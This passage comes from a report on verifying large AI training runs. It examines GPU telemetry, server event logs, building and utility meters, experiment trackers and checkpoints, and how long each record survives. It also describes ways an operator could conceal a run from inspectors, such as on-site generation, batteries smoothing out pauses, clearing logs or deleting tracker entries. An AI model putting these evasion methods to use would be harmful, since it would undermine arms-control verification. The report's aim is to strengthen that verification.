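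According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the agent collects each GPU's model and serial number, and the server's name, network addresses and last start time. An inspector could use the serial numbers to match readings to purchase records, or to check whether a chip had moved between sites.

The service also checks every day that Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs are genuine and that nobody has altered their firmware (built-in low-level software). These checks make counterfeit or modified chips easier to detect, but they do not prove that every power reading is accurate.

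Enrolment is voluntary, and installing the agent does not necessarily give Nvidia a copy of the readings, because the agent can write them to local files or send them to a different monitoring system (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia names the cloud companies Lambda and IREN as early users. It is not publicly known whether any frontier developer has enrolled its training clusters.

### What the BMC stores

The BMC measures the server as a whole, including temperatures, fans and total power. Administrators can reach it over the network through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. CryptoLabs' *Dell PowerEdge SEL Reference* lists one Redfish address for a Dell server's power data and another for its event log, so a short script could collect both from all 1,250 servers in the example run. Redfish sets no common interval for collecting readings, so the power history depends on how often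 the operator's software requests them and where it stores them.

The BMC itself stores events such as hardware faults and restarts, without any outside collector, in a system event log held in memory that keeps its contents without power. When server gpu0417 failed on March 6, its BMC might have logged a fault at about 21:00, which would support the scheduler's entry for the failure. The log would not name the job or its user.

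The logs have little room for these events, and manufacturers handle a full log differently. Intel's *BIOS Will Display a Warning Message When the System Event Log (SEL) is Full* describes server boards with room for 92 entries. A typical restart adds several; at five per restart, the log would fill after about 18 restarts. The board then records nothing more until someone clears the log. Lenovo's *The event log* describes the management module of its BladeCenter servers, which gives a warning when the log is 75 per cent full. Once the log is full, the module deletes the oldest entries to make room for new ones.

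An older Dell manual describes a log that discards new events when full and advises administrators to clear it at 80 per cent. According to Nvidia's *System Log*, the BMC on Nvidia's BlueField, a processor that handles a server's network traffic, removes the oldest event instead, and administrators can set the log's capacity. Several of these documents cover hardware much older than a 2026 training cluster would use, so they are better evidence of how logs differ in behaviour than of how much current logs hold.

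An inspector needs to know which method a server uses before interpreting a gap in its log. If the inspector examines the example cluster in December 2026, a server that stops recording when full may have filled its log in 2025 and contain nothing from the run, even though nobody deleted anything. On a server that overwrites old entries, events from the run would be missing only if enough later events had replaced them or someone had cleared the log.

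Dell servers also keep a Lifecycle log, which covers firmware updates, configuration changes, and storage and network device events. According to a manual for one older version of Dell's BMC software, the server compresses and archives this log when it reaches 800 kilobytes. Clearing the system event log creates an entry in the Lifecycle log, according to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article, and that entry includes the user's name and network address, according to the article's Italian version. Dell has advised customers to clear full logs, so one such entry would mean little. It would need more explanation if the same user cleared all 1,250 logs the day before an inspection.

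Power readings from the two paths can also be compared. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* cites an estimate that GPUs account for about 60 per cent of the power in multi-GPU servers. If the database recorded eight GPUs drawing 600 watts each, or 4.8 kilowatts in total, the BMC should have measured roughly 8 kilowatts for the server. If the BMC measured 8 kilowatts while the database showed the GPUs idle, the difference would need an explanation. But the same operator usually controls both paths, so rack and building meters would provide a more independent comparison.

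### Two clusters with detailed records

The Execution-Idle study shows how much data a cluster can record when someone chooses to collect it. Between February 4 and March 7, 2026, the researchers took per-second readings of power, activity, clock speeds and network traffic from 756 Nvidia GPUs of several generations. They matched the readings, which filled 162 gigabytes, to Slurm jobs.

Their main finding concerns "execution-idle" time, when a program is loaded on a GPU but the chip does almost nothing for at least five seconds. They define almost nothing as less than 5 per cent activity in computing and memory and less than one gigabyte per second of communication. In jobs lasting two hours or more, GPUs were in this state for 19.7 per cent of the time that a program was loaded and used 10.7 per cent of the energy in it. In training jobs, the shares were 13 per cent of the time and 6 per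 cent of the energy.

GPUs also spent part of each allocation with no program loaded, for example while a job downloaded a large model. Across the longer jobs, this took up 24 per cent of allocated GPU time, and execution-idle took up another 15 per cent. The scheduler would count all the allocated time, although the chips were visibly working for only 61 per cent of it. A large training run is probably busier, since its operator loses more when chips are idle, but the same measurements would show how much of its 21.6 million GPU-hours involved work.

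Power readings alone can be misleading. One of the cluster's L40S GPUs drew about 110 watts while a program was loaded but idle, and about 35 watts after the program ended, so an inspector could not treat 110 watts as proof of computation. But if the scheduler had no job for that GPU, the extra power would be good evidence that someone had loaded a program outside the scheduler.

Cankur and colleagues analysed a larger system, Perlmutter, which has 1,792 GPU servers and 7,168 Nvidia A100 GPUs. They used readings taken every 10 seconds from March 1 to April 1, 2025. The readings lacked job numbers, so the researchers matched them to Slurm jobs by server and time. Of the 75,703 jobs left after data cleaning, about 85 per cent used a single server, and none ran longer than 48 hours, the limit set by the system's queue rules. The example run would need at least 45 successive jobs under such a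 limit.

The researchers removed some data that an inspector would want, although doing so made sense for a study of normal scientific work. They excluded readings that matched no job, which would include work run outside the scheduler. They also excluded all jobs from staff accounts, which often involve maintenance or testing but could include an administrator's undeclared training run. The Execution-Idle study also discarded readings that could not be reliably assigned to a job. A data set prepared for research may therefore lack the entries that matter most for verification, even if the original system recorded them, so a duty to keep telemetry would need to cover the original readings.

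### Estimating the arithmetic

Activity counters can turn the scheduler's upper bound on the arithmetic into an estimate. Cankur and colleagues multiply the share of time that an arithmetic unit was active by its peak rate. Extended to a whole training run, the calculation is:

**estimated FLOP = GPU-seconds × peak FLOP per second × average activity**

The example run's 21.6 million GPU-hours equal about 7.8 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to an H100's peak for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the run used at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If tensor activity averaged 40 per cent, the estimate would be 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the scheduler's records alone could not establish that the run complied, but the telemetry would suggest that it did.

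This estimate depends on more assumptions than the upper bound. The peak rate varies with the number format. A chip may perform twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the inspector would need evidence of which format the developer used, probably from the training settings. A chip running below its maximum clock speed also performs fewer operations for the same activity percentage, but the inspector could correct for this using stored clock readings.

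Downsampling has little effect on this calculation, because the average of 90 days of hourly averages is the same as the average of the underlying one-second readings if none are missing. An inspector who arrived six months later could still make the estimate from CloudWatch's hourly values, provided the operator had collected tensor activity. Power readings would be a poor substitute, because a chip limited by the speed of memory could use a great deal of energy while performing arithmetic far below its peak rate. Memory speed was the main limit for 81 per cent of jobs on Perlmutter.

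### Telling training from other work

An agreement might limit training but allow inference, which means running finished models for customers. The two use the same chips but produce different patterns of readings. Training repeatedly passes data forward through the model, then works backward to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The backward pass, which inference does not need, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

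Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether basic NVML readings are enough to tell the difference. They used nine counters, taken once a second:

- GPU and memory utilisation, and the amount of memory in use
- power and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- data sent to and received from the rest of the server

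They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training runs and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify training runs from features such as average power and regular patterns over time. The classifier had no access to the AI models' code, parameters or training data.

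The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy on the study's own test corpus. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 31 of every 1,000 other jobs, so a positive result would be a reason to check other records, not a finding of a violation. Accuracy falls when someone disguises the workload, and the method assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings.

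The test runs were also small, with at most eight GPUs in a server and about 117 GPU-hours in total. The example run would use 10,000 GPUs and provide about 260,000 half-minute windows from each, so an inspector could examine the overall pattern without relying on any single window. But if the classifier consistently mistook a particular kind of simulation for training, more data from that simulation would not correct the mistake.

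Retention is a larger obstacle for a retrospective inspection. The classifier achieved its headline result on 30-second windows, each with 30 readings of every counter, and did almost as well with five-second windows. By default, Nvidia's exporter takes only one reading every 30 seconds. CloudWatch can store one-second readings, but keeps them at that resolution for only three hours. Researchers could train another classifier on coarser data, but the 98.2 per cent figure would not apply to it. In December, an inspector could use the published method on the example run only if the operator had kept one-second readings since the spring.

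## What do the building and the electricity supplier measure?

All the power a server uses passes through the building's electrical system, where meters can record it without any software on the server. These meters' readings are usually coarser than those from the chips and contain nothing about the program running. But the meter at the grid connection normally belongs to the electricity supplier or network company, so the data center's operator cannot easily change its records.

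### From the grid connection to the server

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, and the supplier's billing meter usually measures it at or near the connection. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear directs the power to different parts of the building. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses batteries to keep the computers running after a grid failure, normally for long enough to start the backup generators. Floor-standing distribution units then split the supply into circuits, which feed the power units in each rack. These resemble large power strips and often have built-in meters. Some of the site's electricity runs the cooling equipment and lights rather than going to the racks.

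The table gives the usual arrangement, although contracts and local rules can change who owns a meter.

| Point | Usual owner of the meter | Interval between readings | Where the readings go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Electricity supplier or network company | Commonly 15 minutes to an hour | Billing and market systems, often with a copy for the customer |
| Transformers, switchgear and UPS | Building operator | Set by the operator | Building-management or DCIM software |
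| Floor and rack power units | Building operator or tenant | Seconds to hours, as configured | DCIM software |
| Server | Owner of the server | As configured | BMC, then monitoring software |

Data-center infrastructure management (DCIM) software collects power, cooling and equipment data for the facility. One such product, Power IQ, can collect readings at intervals from 15 seconds to 24 hours, according to Sunbird's *Features and Benefits* (2024). Sunbird's *Power IQ 8.0.0 User Guide* (2018) distinguishes rack power units that measure each outlet from those that measure only the incoming supply. An inspector could see what a single server drew if the unit measured each outlet, but otherwise would have only one total for everything the unit supplied.

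Power IQ also lets administrators record which server is plugged into which outlet. If the operator of the example cluster had kept that record up to date, an inspector could look up gpu0417, the server that failed on March 6, and check whether its power fell at 21:00. Some rack units do not measure power directly, and Power IQ can estimate it for them using an assumed voltage, so an inspector should ask which readings are measurements.

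### What the building's software keeps

DCIM products tend to keep averages for much longer than detailed readings. Fujitsu's *ServerView Resource Coordinator VE Setup Guide*, the manual for an older server-management product, lists how long the product keeps each type of power reading. The last column of the table applies the default retention periods to the example run, which ended on May 31, 2026.

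| Readings | Default retention | Maximum retention | Left on December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 1 month | 12 months | None |
| Hourly | 1 month | 60 months | None |
| Daily | 12 months | 120 months | Whole run |
| Monthly | 60 months | 300 months | Whole run |

Daily averages would still show that the cluster drew far more power during those 90 days than when it was idle. The two-hour pause on March 9 would barely show, because it would lower that day's average by only about 7 per cent.

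Power IQ similarly combines raw readings into hourly values, then daily and monthly ones, and stores the minimum and maximum with each average. The administrator decides how long to keep each level. An optional archive holds raw readings after they leave the main tables, for two days by default. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, reported that an earlier version could keep the combined values for up to ten years. Schneider Electric keeps sensor history in its EcoStruxure IT software for up to four years.

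Building-management systems, which control cooling and ventilation, often store each reading first in a small controller near the equipment. These controllers hold a fixed number of records, so how far back their history goes depends on how often they take readings. Johnson Controls' *Trend Extension Attributes* describes a default buffer of 144 readings. Distech Controls' *Histories Guide* (2022) gives an example of a controller that keeps its last 500 records, and Schneider Electric's *Trend Logging in an AS* describes an ordinary log of 1,000 records and an extended log of 100,000.

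| Log | Records | Time to fill at one reading every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson Controls, default | 144 | 36 hours |
| Distech Controls, example | 500 | 5 days |
| Schneider Electric, ordinary | 1,000 | 10 days |
| Johnson Controls, maximum | 5,000 | 52 days |
| Schneider Electric, extended | 100,000 | 2.9 years |

A controller's short memory matters less if a central computer copies its records. In the Distech example, the central computer can keep an unlimited number of records. According to Siemens' *Trend Data Storage*, Siemens' controllers can keep logging while the central system is disconnected and send it the missing readings later. An inspector who arrived soon after such a disconnection might therefore find data in a controller that the central database lacked.

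The central database can run out of space. Siemens' *Concept of Deleting History Data* describes how its building-management software, Desigo CC, deletes readings older than a limit set by the operator, such as three months. If the database becomes 90 per cent full, the software deletes everything older than a shorter minimum period, such as one month. If that does not free enough space, it deletes another 10 per cent of each type of data, even if the data is newer than the minimum period. Siemens warns that this last step may breach legal retention rules.

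The example run could trigger such a deletion. If the operator stored one power reading a minute for each of the 1,250 servers, the readings would take up about 100 megabytes a day, at Siemens' figure of 0.057 kilobytes per reading. The smaller of the two databases that Desigo CC supports holds 10 gigabytes, so it would reach the 90 per cent mark after roughly 88 days, even if it started empty. With a one-month minimum, the software would then delete the readings from about the first two months of the run, two days before the run ended. The larger database holds 250 gigabytes and would last about six years at the same rate.

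Routine maintenance can also erase the power history. When an administrator removes a rack power unit from Power IQ, the software deletes all the data collected from it. Sunbird advises administrators who want to keep the data to mark the unit as decommissioned instead. An operator who replaced the example cluster's racks after the run could lose the old racks' power history by removing their power units from the software.

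These records are also easy to change deliberately. In Schneider Electric's *Data Center Expert*, an administrator can delete all sensor data up to a chosen date. Distech's software includes an editor for stored readings, which users may need to remove faulty values. Its separate audit history records changes to the system's settings and could help an inspector find out who reconfigured a log. However, the operator usually controls all these records, as it does the chip readings.

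### The supplier's billing meter

A large customer's billing meter commonly records the energy used in each short interval as well as a running total. The supplier bills the customer from these readings. In many electricity markets, the grid operator also uses them for settlement, the calculation of what each supplier owes for the electricity its customers used in each period. Several organisations may therefore hold copies of the readings.

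A meter that records every 15 minutes produces 35,040 readings a year, which would take up about 2 megabytes at the storage rate Siemens gives for its own software. As with job records, saving storage space is a poor reason to delete the readings, though suppliers may have other reasons, including customers' privacy.

How long an electricity supplier keeps meter readings depends on local regulation, market rules and the supplier's own policy, so an inspector would need to check the rules for each site. A supplier may keep monthly totals after deleting the interval readings.

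The billing meter's main advantage is that the data center does not control it. The supplier loses money if the readings are too low, and the customer does if they are too high, so both have a reason to notice errors. An operator who wanted to hide the example run could delete the rack readings but would need someone else's help to change the supplier's copy.

That protection is weaker when the suspected party is a government, because a state that secretly sponsored a prohibited run might also own the electricity company or be able to give it orders. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers how another state could obtain energy data without the host's approval, either by acquiring grid records through espionage or by measuring activity on the grid with its own devices. The paper cautions that coarse measurements may reveal only large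 violations.

### Finding a 14-megawatt run

An inspector who wants to compare the billing meter with the computers' power has to allow for cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the standard measure of this overhead:

**PUE = energy used by the whole facility ÷ energy used by the computing equipment**

A PUE of 1.5 means that the facility uses half a unit of energy on cooling and other overhead for every unit that reaches the computers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) states that computing can account for as much as 90 per cent of a site's load, which corresponds to a PUE of about 1.11.

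If each GPU in the example run needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the 10,000 GPUs draw 14 megawatts and use about 30 gigawatt-hours over 90 days. The 1.4-kilowatt figure is reasonable but probably a little high. Vercellino and colleagues cite tests in which an H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training. With eight GPUs per server and a PUE of 1.11, the rating works out to about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU and the measured peak to about 1.2. An inspector who saw an extra 14 megawatts could therefore infer roughly 10,000 to 12,000 H100s, but only if they knew the chip model.

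At a site with a 20-megawatt connection, the run would use 70 per cent of the capacity. If everything else used a steady 5 megawatts, the reading on the billing meter would rise to about 19 megawatts on March 2 and fall back on May 31. The change would be visible even in monthly totals, since use over 30 days would rise from 3.6 to 13.7 gigawatt-hours.

The interval readings would also show interruptions to the run. In the study by Vercellino and colleagues, an idle server drew about 12 per cent of its rated power. If the example cluster behaved similarly, its load would fall from 14 megawatts to about 2 during each one. The pause on March 9, from 9:30 to 11:30, would appear as eight consecutive low readings, and the half-hour restart on March 6 would appear as two.

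At a campus with a 500-megawatt supply, the same run would use 2.8 per cent of the capacity. If the rest of the campus drew 400 megawatts and its demand varied by 5 per cent during the day, that 20-megawatt variation could easily hide the run. A developer could also start the run as another customer's work ended, so that total demand hardly changed.

Meters on individual buildings would make the run easier to detect. If the campus had ten buildings of 50 megawatts each and the run occupied one of them, the run would use 28 per cent of that building's capacity. But the operator would normally own the building meters, so on a large campus the readings detailed enough to reveal the run are likely to be ones the operator can alter. The independent meter is likely to cover too much other activity to reveal it.

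Comparing the two could still expose missing records. Suppose the billing meter at the 20-megawatt site averaged 19 megawatts while the rack records totaled 4.5 megawatts. The implied PUE would be 4.2, far too high for a modern AI data center, so the inspector would look for equipment missing from the rack records. At the large campus, the same omission would raise the PUE only from an expected 1.11 to about 1.15, and warmer weather might also explain that increase.

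### Power profiles scaled to a whole facility

Vercellino and colleagues measured how AI work uses power, then simulated the power a whole data center would draw. They recorded processor and GPU power every tenth of a second on a US national laboratory's servers, each with four H100 GPUs. The servers ran three types of work: fine-tuning a language model (adapting an existing model to a new task), training an image generator, and answering prompts with a language model. The largest training and fine-tuning jobs used 16 servers, or 64 GPUs.

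Power varied within a job. After about three minutes of loading, the power used by fine-tuning rose and fell as it switched between calculation and communication. The power used to train an image model on 16 servers ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts because the program regularly paused training to generate test images. Both the average power and the size of the fluctuations grew in proportion to the number of servers.

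The researchers simulated a 10-megawatt site with about 2,840 of these servers, or 11,360 GPUs. They filled it with the measured training and fine-tuning jobs, using submission patterns based on records from Shanghai AI Lab, and calculated its power for every minute of a year. The table shows the results at different levels of occupancy, meaning the average share of servers running a job. The figures exclude cooling and other overhead.

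| Average occupancy | Jobs submitted per day | Mean power | Median power | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,530 | 2.4 MW | 2.2 MW | 6.1 MW |
| 40% | 5,060 | 3.6 MW | 3.3 MW | 7.3 MW |
| 60% | 7,590 | 4.7 MW | 4.7 MW | 7.3 MW |
| 80% | 10,120 | 5.9 MW | 7.0 MW | 7.3 MW |

At 80 per cent occupancy, the site drew between 7.0 and 7.3 megawatts for half of the year. It was receiving about 10,000 small jobs a day, and queued jobs started as others finished, which kept the servers full. An inspector might easily mistake such a steady load for one large training run.

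The simulated site also never drew more than about 73 per cent of its rated 10 megawatts, even with every server occupied. An inspector who assumed that a full site draws its rated power would conclude that more than a quarter of these servers were idle.

These results come from one server design and a small set of jobs, and no real 10-megawatt facility was available to test the simulation against. The largest measured job used less than 1 per cent of the GPUs in the example run. The simulation is good evidence that many small jobs can produce a flat load, but it does not show the load profile of a frontier training run at the grid connection.

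### What power readings cannot identify

More frequent readings might help distinguish one run from many. GPUs working on a single run calculate and communicate largely in step, so the fluctuations in their power draw add up, while those from independent jobs partly cancel out. If 100 similar jobs vary independently, their combined fluctuation is about ten times that of one job, compared with 100 times if they all vary together. These changes can happen within seconds, so a 15-minute average removes them.

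Over longer periods, a pause in the whole load would suggest one large run, as it would in the scheduler's hourly totals. But a site-wide fault could also stop thousands of independent jobs at once, and an operator could keep the load up during a pause in training by starting other work. An inspector would need the scheduler's records to tell these cases apart.

Daily patterns in a site's load are some evidence of whether it trains models or serves customers. Vercellino and colleagues also simulated a 1-megawatt site that answered users' prompts, based on request patterns published by Microsoft. Its load rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was higher on weekdays. The daily pattern weakened when the site was busy, because its servers reached their limit. The simulated training site also had a daily cycle at moderate occupancy, because people submitted more jobs during the day and evening.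 Neither a daily cycle nor a flat load therefore proves which kind of work a site was doing.

Power readings cannot identify the model being trained, because two developers could train different models on the same chips and use similar amounts of electricity. The readings can identify the customer only if the meter covers equipment that no other customer uses. In a shared building, an inspector would need the lease or the server assignments to connect a load to a company.

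Low readings can be more conclusive. If a complete record of a site's electricity, including any it generated itself, shows that it never used more than 1 megawatt between March and May, the example run could not have taken place there. The run's servers, if they resembled those in the study, would have drawn about that much even when idle, without counting cooling. The inspector could rule out the site without knowing anything about its customers or software.

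### Power that the grid meter misses

That conclusion requires a record of every source of electricity. If the 20-megawatt site had its own 14-megawatt gas plant, the operator could run the example cluster from it while the grid meter still showed 5 megawatts. Some large AI sites already have substantial gas generation, such as the plant at Abilene and the turbines that supply Colossus 2. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center inside a power plant as a way to evade energy monitoring.

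An inspector would therefore need the generators' output readings too. These usually belong to whoever runs the plant, which may be the data center's operator. Fuel deliveries could provide an independent check, because a gas supplier normally meters what it sells. Solar panels on the site could also mislead an inspector, because they would reduce the grid reading during the day and make a steady training run appear to use more power at night.

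Automatic switches can move a data center to backup power during a grid disturbance, so a sudden fall in the grid meter's reading does not prove that the computers stopped. Vercellino and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in Virginia in which 1.5 gigawatts of load dropped off the grid within 82 seconds after a fault on a power line.

Batteries are much less useful for hiding a long run's total energy. A battery that can supply 14 megawatts for four hours holds 56 megawatt-hours, about 0.2 per cent of what the example run needs. The operator would have to recharge it hundreds of times, and the grid meter would record that energy unless it was generated on site.

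Such a battery could still hide the pauses. During the two-hour stop on March 9, the cluster's load fell by about 12 megawatts. If the battery charged at 12 megawatts throughout the stop, it would absorb 24 megawatt-hours and keep the grid reading steady. The operator could then release the energy slowly over several days, lowering the reading by too little to attract attention. An inspector would need the battery's own charging records to find the pause.

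## What do developers keep about a training run?

The developer's own software and staff produce the records that identify which model came out of a run, and an inspector would struggle to get them from anyone else. Scheduler records and power readings don't identify the model.

### What a run leaves behind

Before a run, engineers write a configuration file that sets the size of the model, how far each update moves its parameters, and many other options. The training program reads this file, then processes the data in batches, updating the parameters after each one. Each update is called a step. At one step every ten seconds, the example run would take about 778,000 steps.

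An inspector with the right records could repeat part of the run by loading a checkpoint, training on the same data for the same number of steps, and comparing the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Proposals for training transcripts depend on this kind of check. The table shows which records the check requires.

| Record | How it comes to be saved | Needed to repeat part of the run? |
|---|---|---|
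| Configuration file | Engineers write it, and keep it by habit | Yes |
| Code version | Automatically, if the tracker's settings allow it | Yes |
| Container image (the packaged software the run used) | Automatically when engineers build it, but they may clear out old images | Yes, or a full list of software versions |
| List and order of training data | By habit, unless the data-loading program writes it out | Yes |
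| Random seeds (starting values for random choices) | Usually as part of the configuration | Yes, for a close match |
| Loss curve | Automatically, once engineers connect a tracker | No, but the repeat should reproduce it |
| Hardware-failure notes | Software logs the fault; engineers explain it by habit | No, but they help explain restarts |
| Checkpoints | Automatically, at an interval the engineers choose | Yes |
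| Evaluation results | By habit, or automatically if tests are part of the run | No |

One missing record can make others much less useful. Developers normally record a code version as a commit identifier, a string of characters that points to one state of their code repository. If the developer has since deleted the repository, the identifier points to nothing. Even with every record in the table, the repeated section might not match the original exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

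### What an experiment tracker logs

An experiment tracker consists of a small library that the training program calls and a server that stores what the library sends. Engineers add a few lines of code to the program to open an entry in the tracker and record the loss there after each step. Weights & Biases and MLflow, two widely used trackers, both call each entry a "run", although one training run may produce several entries.

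A restarted program can often continue the same tracker entry. If the example run's engineers set it up this way, a single loss curve would cover both the server failure on March 6 and the new job on March 9. The tracker would then link the two jobs, which the scheduler does not do.

Trackers also collect some of the hardware readings described earlier. Weights & Biases automatically logs each GPU's power, utilisation, temperature, clock speeds and memory errors. Its reference page gives an interval of 15 seconds, while its page *How often are system metrics collected?* gives 10. At 15 seconds, the example run would produce about 5.2 billion power readings. But the tracker reads only the server it runs on, so if engineers connected it to a single process, it would cover eight of the 10,000 GPUs.

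The standard Nvidia readings do not include tensor activity, but engineers can import it from Nvidia's exporter. The standard readings for Google's own AI chips include a comparable measure.

MLflow's *System Metrics* describes a tracker that collects less by default. An engineer has to turn on hardware readings, and Nvidia GPUs also require an extra package. MLflow then takes a reading every 10 seconds. In the guide's example, the entry also includes the user's name and the program that started the run, though the sample code sets neither.

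Weights & Biases also saves whatever the program prints to the screen, which may include error messages and the names of data files. Its documentation is inconsistent about whether it saves the code's commit identifier automatically. One guide tells users to turn on a setting to save the identifier, the list of software dependencies and any uncommitted changes. A support answer says the identifier is saved automatically if the program starts in a folder managed by the version-control system. An inspector would have to check the entries to see what was saved.

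Engineers can also train without a tracker. AMD's Primus training software leaves Weights & Biases off by default for Megatron and TorchTitan, two programs for training large models, according to the company's *Monitoring and logging*. A missing tracker entry is therefore weak evidence that a small laboratory is hiding a run. A missing entry would be much stranger for a run the size of the example, because engineers could hardly manage 90 days of training without watching the loss.

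Individual values in a Weights & Biases log are harder to change than those in an ordinary file. The normal logging command can write only to the current or next step of an entry, so a developer could not use it to change a loss recorded earlier. A developer could still create an entirely false entry. Weights & Biases also lets customers upload runs that they logged offline or on another platform, so an entry may reach the server long after the training it describes.

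### Where the log is stored, and who can delete it

The table compares the main ways of hosting the two trackers.

| Arrangement | Where the log is stored | What happens after a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Weights & Biases, shared cloud | The vendor's Google Cloud account in North America; Enterprise customers can keep files in their own storage | Vendor can restore data for 7 days |
| Weights & Biases, dedicated cloud | A separate system in the vendor's cloud account; files can go to the customer's storage | 7 days by default, but the customer can change this |
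| Weights & Biases, self-managed | The customer's own systems | Customer sets the period |
| MLflow, self-managed | The operator's database and file storage, which may be one local folder | Entry stays in the database, marked as deleted |
| MLflow, hosted by Databricks | Databricks' service | Entry stays for 30 days |

The seven-day period on the shared and dedicated clouds starts when a customer deletes something. It does not apply to data that nobody deletes, so an old run's log might stay on the vendor's cloud for years.

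Storage limits give some customers a reason to delete data. Weights & Biases' *Pricing that works for everyone* lists 5 gigabytes for free accounts and 100 gigabytes for the Pro plan, with more available at $0.03 per gigabyte. Enterprise customers negotiate their own limits. Customers who exceed their limit can have their access restricted until they delete enough data. Loss curves use very little of this space. Recording a thousand values at each of the example run's steps would take about 12 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per value. Model and data files are much larger.

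Deleting a log takes little effort. Weights & Biases' *Delete runs* explains how to search a project for logs by name and delete them together. The files attached to a log, which the company calls artifacts, survive unless the user chooses to delete them too, so an inspector might find a checkpoint whose training log is gone. A deleted log's identifier can still be useful, because nobody can reuse it. An inspector who found an identifier in a job's saved output could try to create a log with it in the same project, and an error would suggest that the original had existed.

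Administrators can also set expiry dates for artifacts. A team's default applies to both existing and new artifacts, and counts from the day each one was created. If an administrator set a 30-day default on May 31, the tracker would mark most artifacts from the first two months of the example run for deletion. Artifacts that already had their own expiry dates would keep them, and artifacts linked to the company's model registry could not have an expiry date.

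The tracker's audit log includes the time of each deletion and the email and network address of whoever made it. On the shared cloud, only Enterprise customers can obtain the log, and each request covers at most seven days, so an inspector would need 13 requests to cover the example run. Weights & Biases advises customers who must keep audit logs for a set period to copy them elsewhere.

A customer that stores its own files can delete them without going through the tracker. Weights & Biases' *Manage bucket storage and costs* warns that operators with access to the storage can delete files directly. The tracker's audit log would then probably have no entry for the deletion. If the storage keeps old versions of files, though, deleted files may remain until the cloud provider's rules remove them.

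MLflow's ordinary delete command changes an entry's status in the database from "active" to "deleted" without removing anything, according to Claudia, who writes a personal blog on software. Databricks' *Delete* likewise describes the command as marking a run for deletion. An inspector with a copy of a self-managed database should search it for entries marked "deleted". On Databricks' hosted service, users can delete every entry created before a chosen date, and the inspector would then have 30 days to find them.

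### The closure of Neptune

Developers can lose training logs when the vendor hosting them closes. Neptune, whose tracker had been adopted by more than 60,000 AI researchers by its own count (SiliconANGLE, 2025), announced its sale to OpenAI on December 3, 2025. It gave customers of its hosted service about three months to export their logs, provided an export tool, and refunded unused subscription time. It first set the closure for March 4, 2026, then moved it to March 5.

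The service closed at 12:00 UTC on March 6, according to Neptune's *Service shutdown overview*. Neptune permanently deleted the remaining settings, metrics, logs and uploaded files. In the example, server gpu0417 failed that same day, four days into the run. A developer who had used hosted Neptune for earlier models would have had to export those models' logs before the shutdown to keep them.

OpenAI could not supply the missing logs either, because Neptune had promised not to transfer customers' content to OpenAI, its new owner. This was a reasonable protection for customers who competed with OpenAI, but it meant that no company took over Neptune's copies.

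Customers who exported their logs kept the information, but Neptune no longer held an independent copy. Before March, an inspector could have compared a developer's files with Neptune's. Afterward, an inspector would have had no record outside the developer's control with which to detect a change to the export. Customers on the older version of the product had the same deadline, March 5, to download past invoices.

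Customers who ran Neptune on their own servers did not face the same deletion, but Neptune planned to delete the packaged copies of its server programs on March 8. Customers who had not downloaded them by then might later have their logs intact but no easy way to read them.

### Checkpoints

A full checkpoint is far larger than any other single record of a run. With a common training method, each parameter needs about 14 bytes:

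- 2 bytes for the working copy of the parameter
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the optimiser, the part of the program that adjusts the parameters, uses to choose the next adjustment

If the example run trained a model with one trillion parameters, each full checkpoint would take up about 14 terabytes. The working copy alone would take up 2 terabytes. Other number formats and optimisers would change these figures.

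Engineers save checkpoints often because a failure erases all the training progress since the last one. If they saved one every hour and kept them all, the checkpoints from the 90-day run would fill about 30,000 terabytes. Teams therefore commonly keep the most recent checkpoints and only some of the older ones. The table gives a rough storage cost based on the $0.03 per gigabyte that Weights & Biases charges Pro customers for extra storage.

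| Full checkpoints kept | Number | Storage | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 2,160 | 30,240 TB | $907,000 |
| One a week, plus the latest three | 16 | 224 TB | $6,700 |
| Two a week, an hour apart | 26 | 364 TB | $10,900 |

Keeping every checkpoint for a year would cost almost $11 million. Keeping only the latest three and one from each week would cost about $81,000, or 0.2 per cent of the cost of the run at $2 per GPU-hour. For a run of this size, cost is therefore a good reason to delete most checkpoints, but not all of them.

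The spacing between checkpoints also affects how much computing it takes to check the run. Repeating the training between two checkpoints would take 1.68 million GPU-hours on the same kind of chip if they were a week apart, and 10,000 if they were an hour apart. A developer who thinned its checkpoints evenly might therefore leave an inspector with plenty of data but no section that is practical to repeat.

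After a run, a developer may also discard the optimiser's averages and keep only the parameters, reducing each checkpoint to 2 terabytes. An inspector could still test what the model can do, but could not accurately repeat the training steps that followed the checkpoint, because the optimiser needs those averages to calculate them.

The tracker's vendor may have no copies of the checkpoints. PyTorch Lightning, a popular package for writing training programs, doesn't upload checkpoints to Weights & Biases unless the developer changes a setting. Checkpoints usually stay in the developer's own storage or in storage it rents from a cloud provider, and which ones get deleted depends on the developer's scripts.

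### Transcripts from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt produces a transcript, which for a coding task might contain the instructions, the model's written reasoning, the commands it ran, the results and the score.

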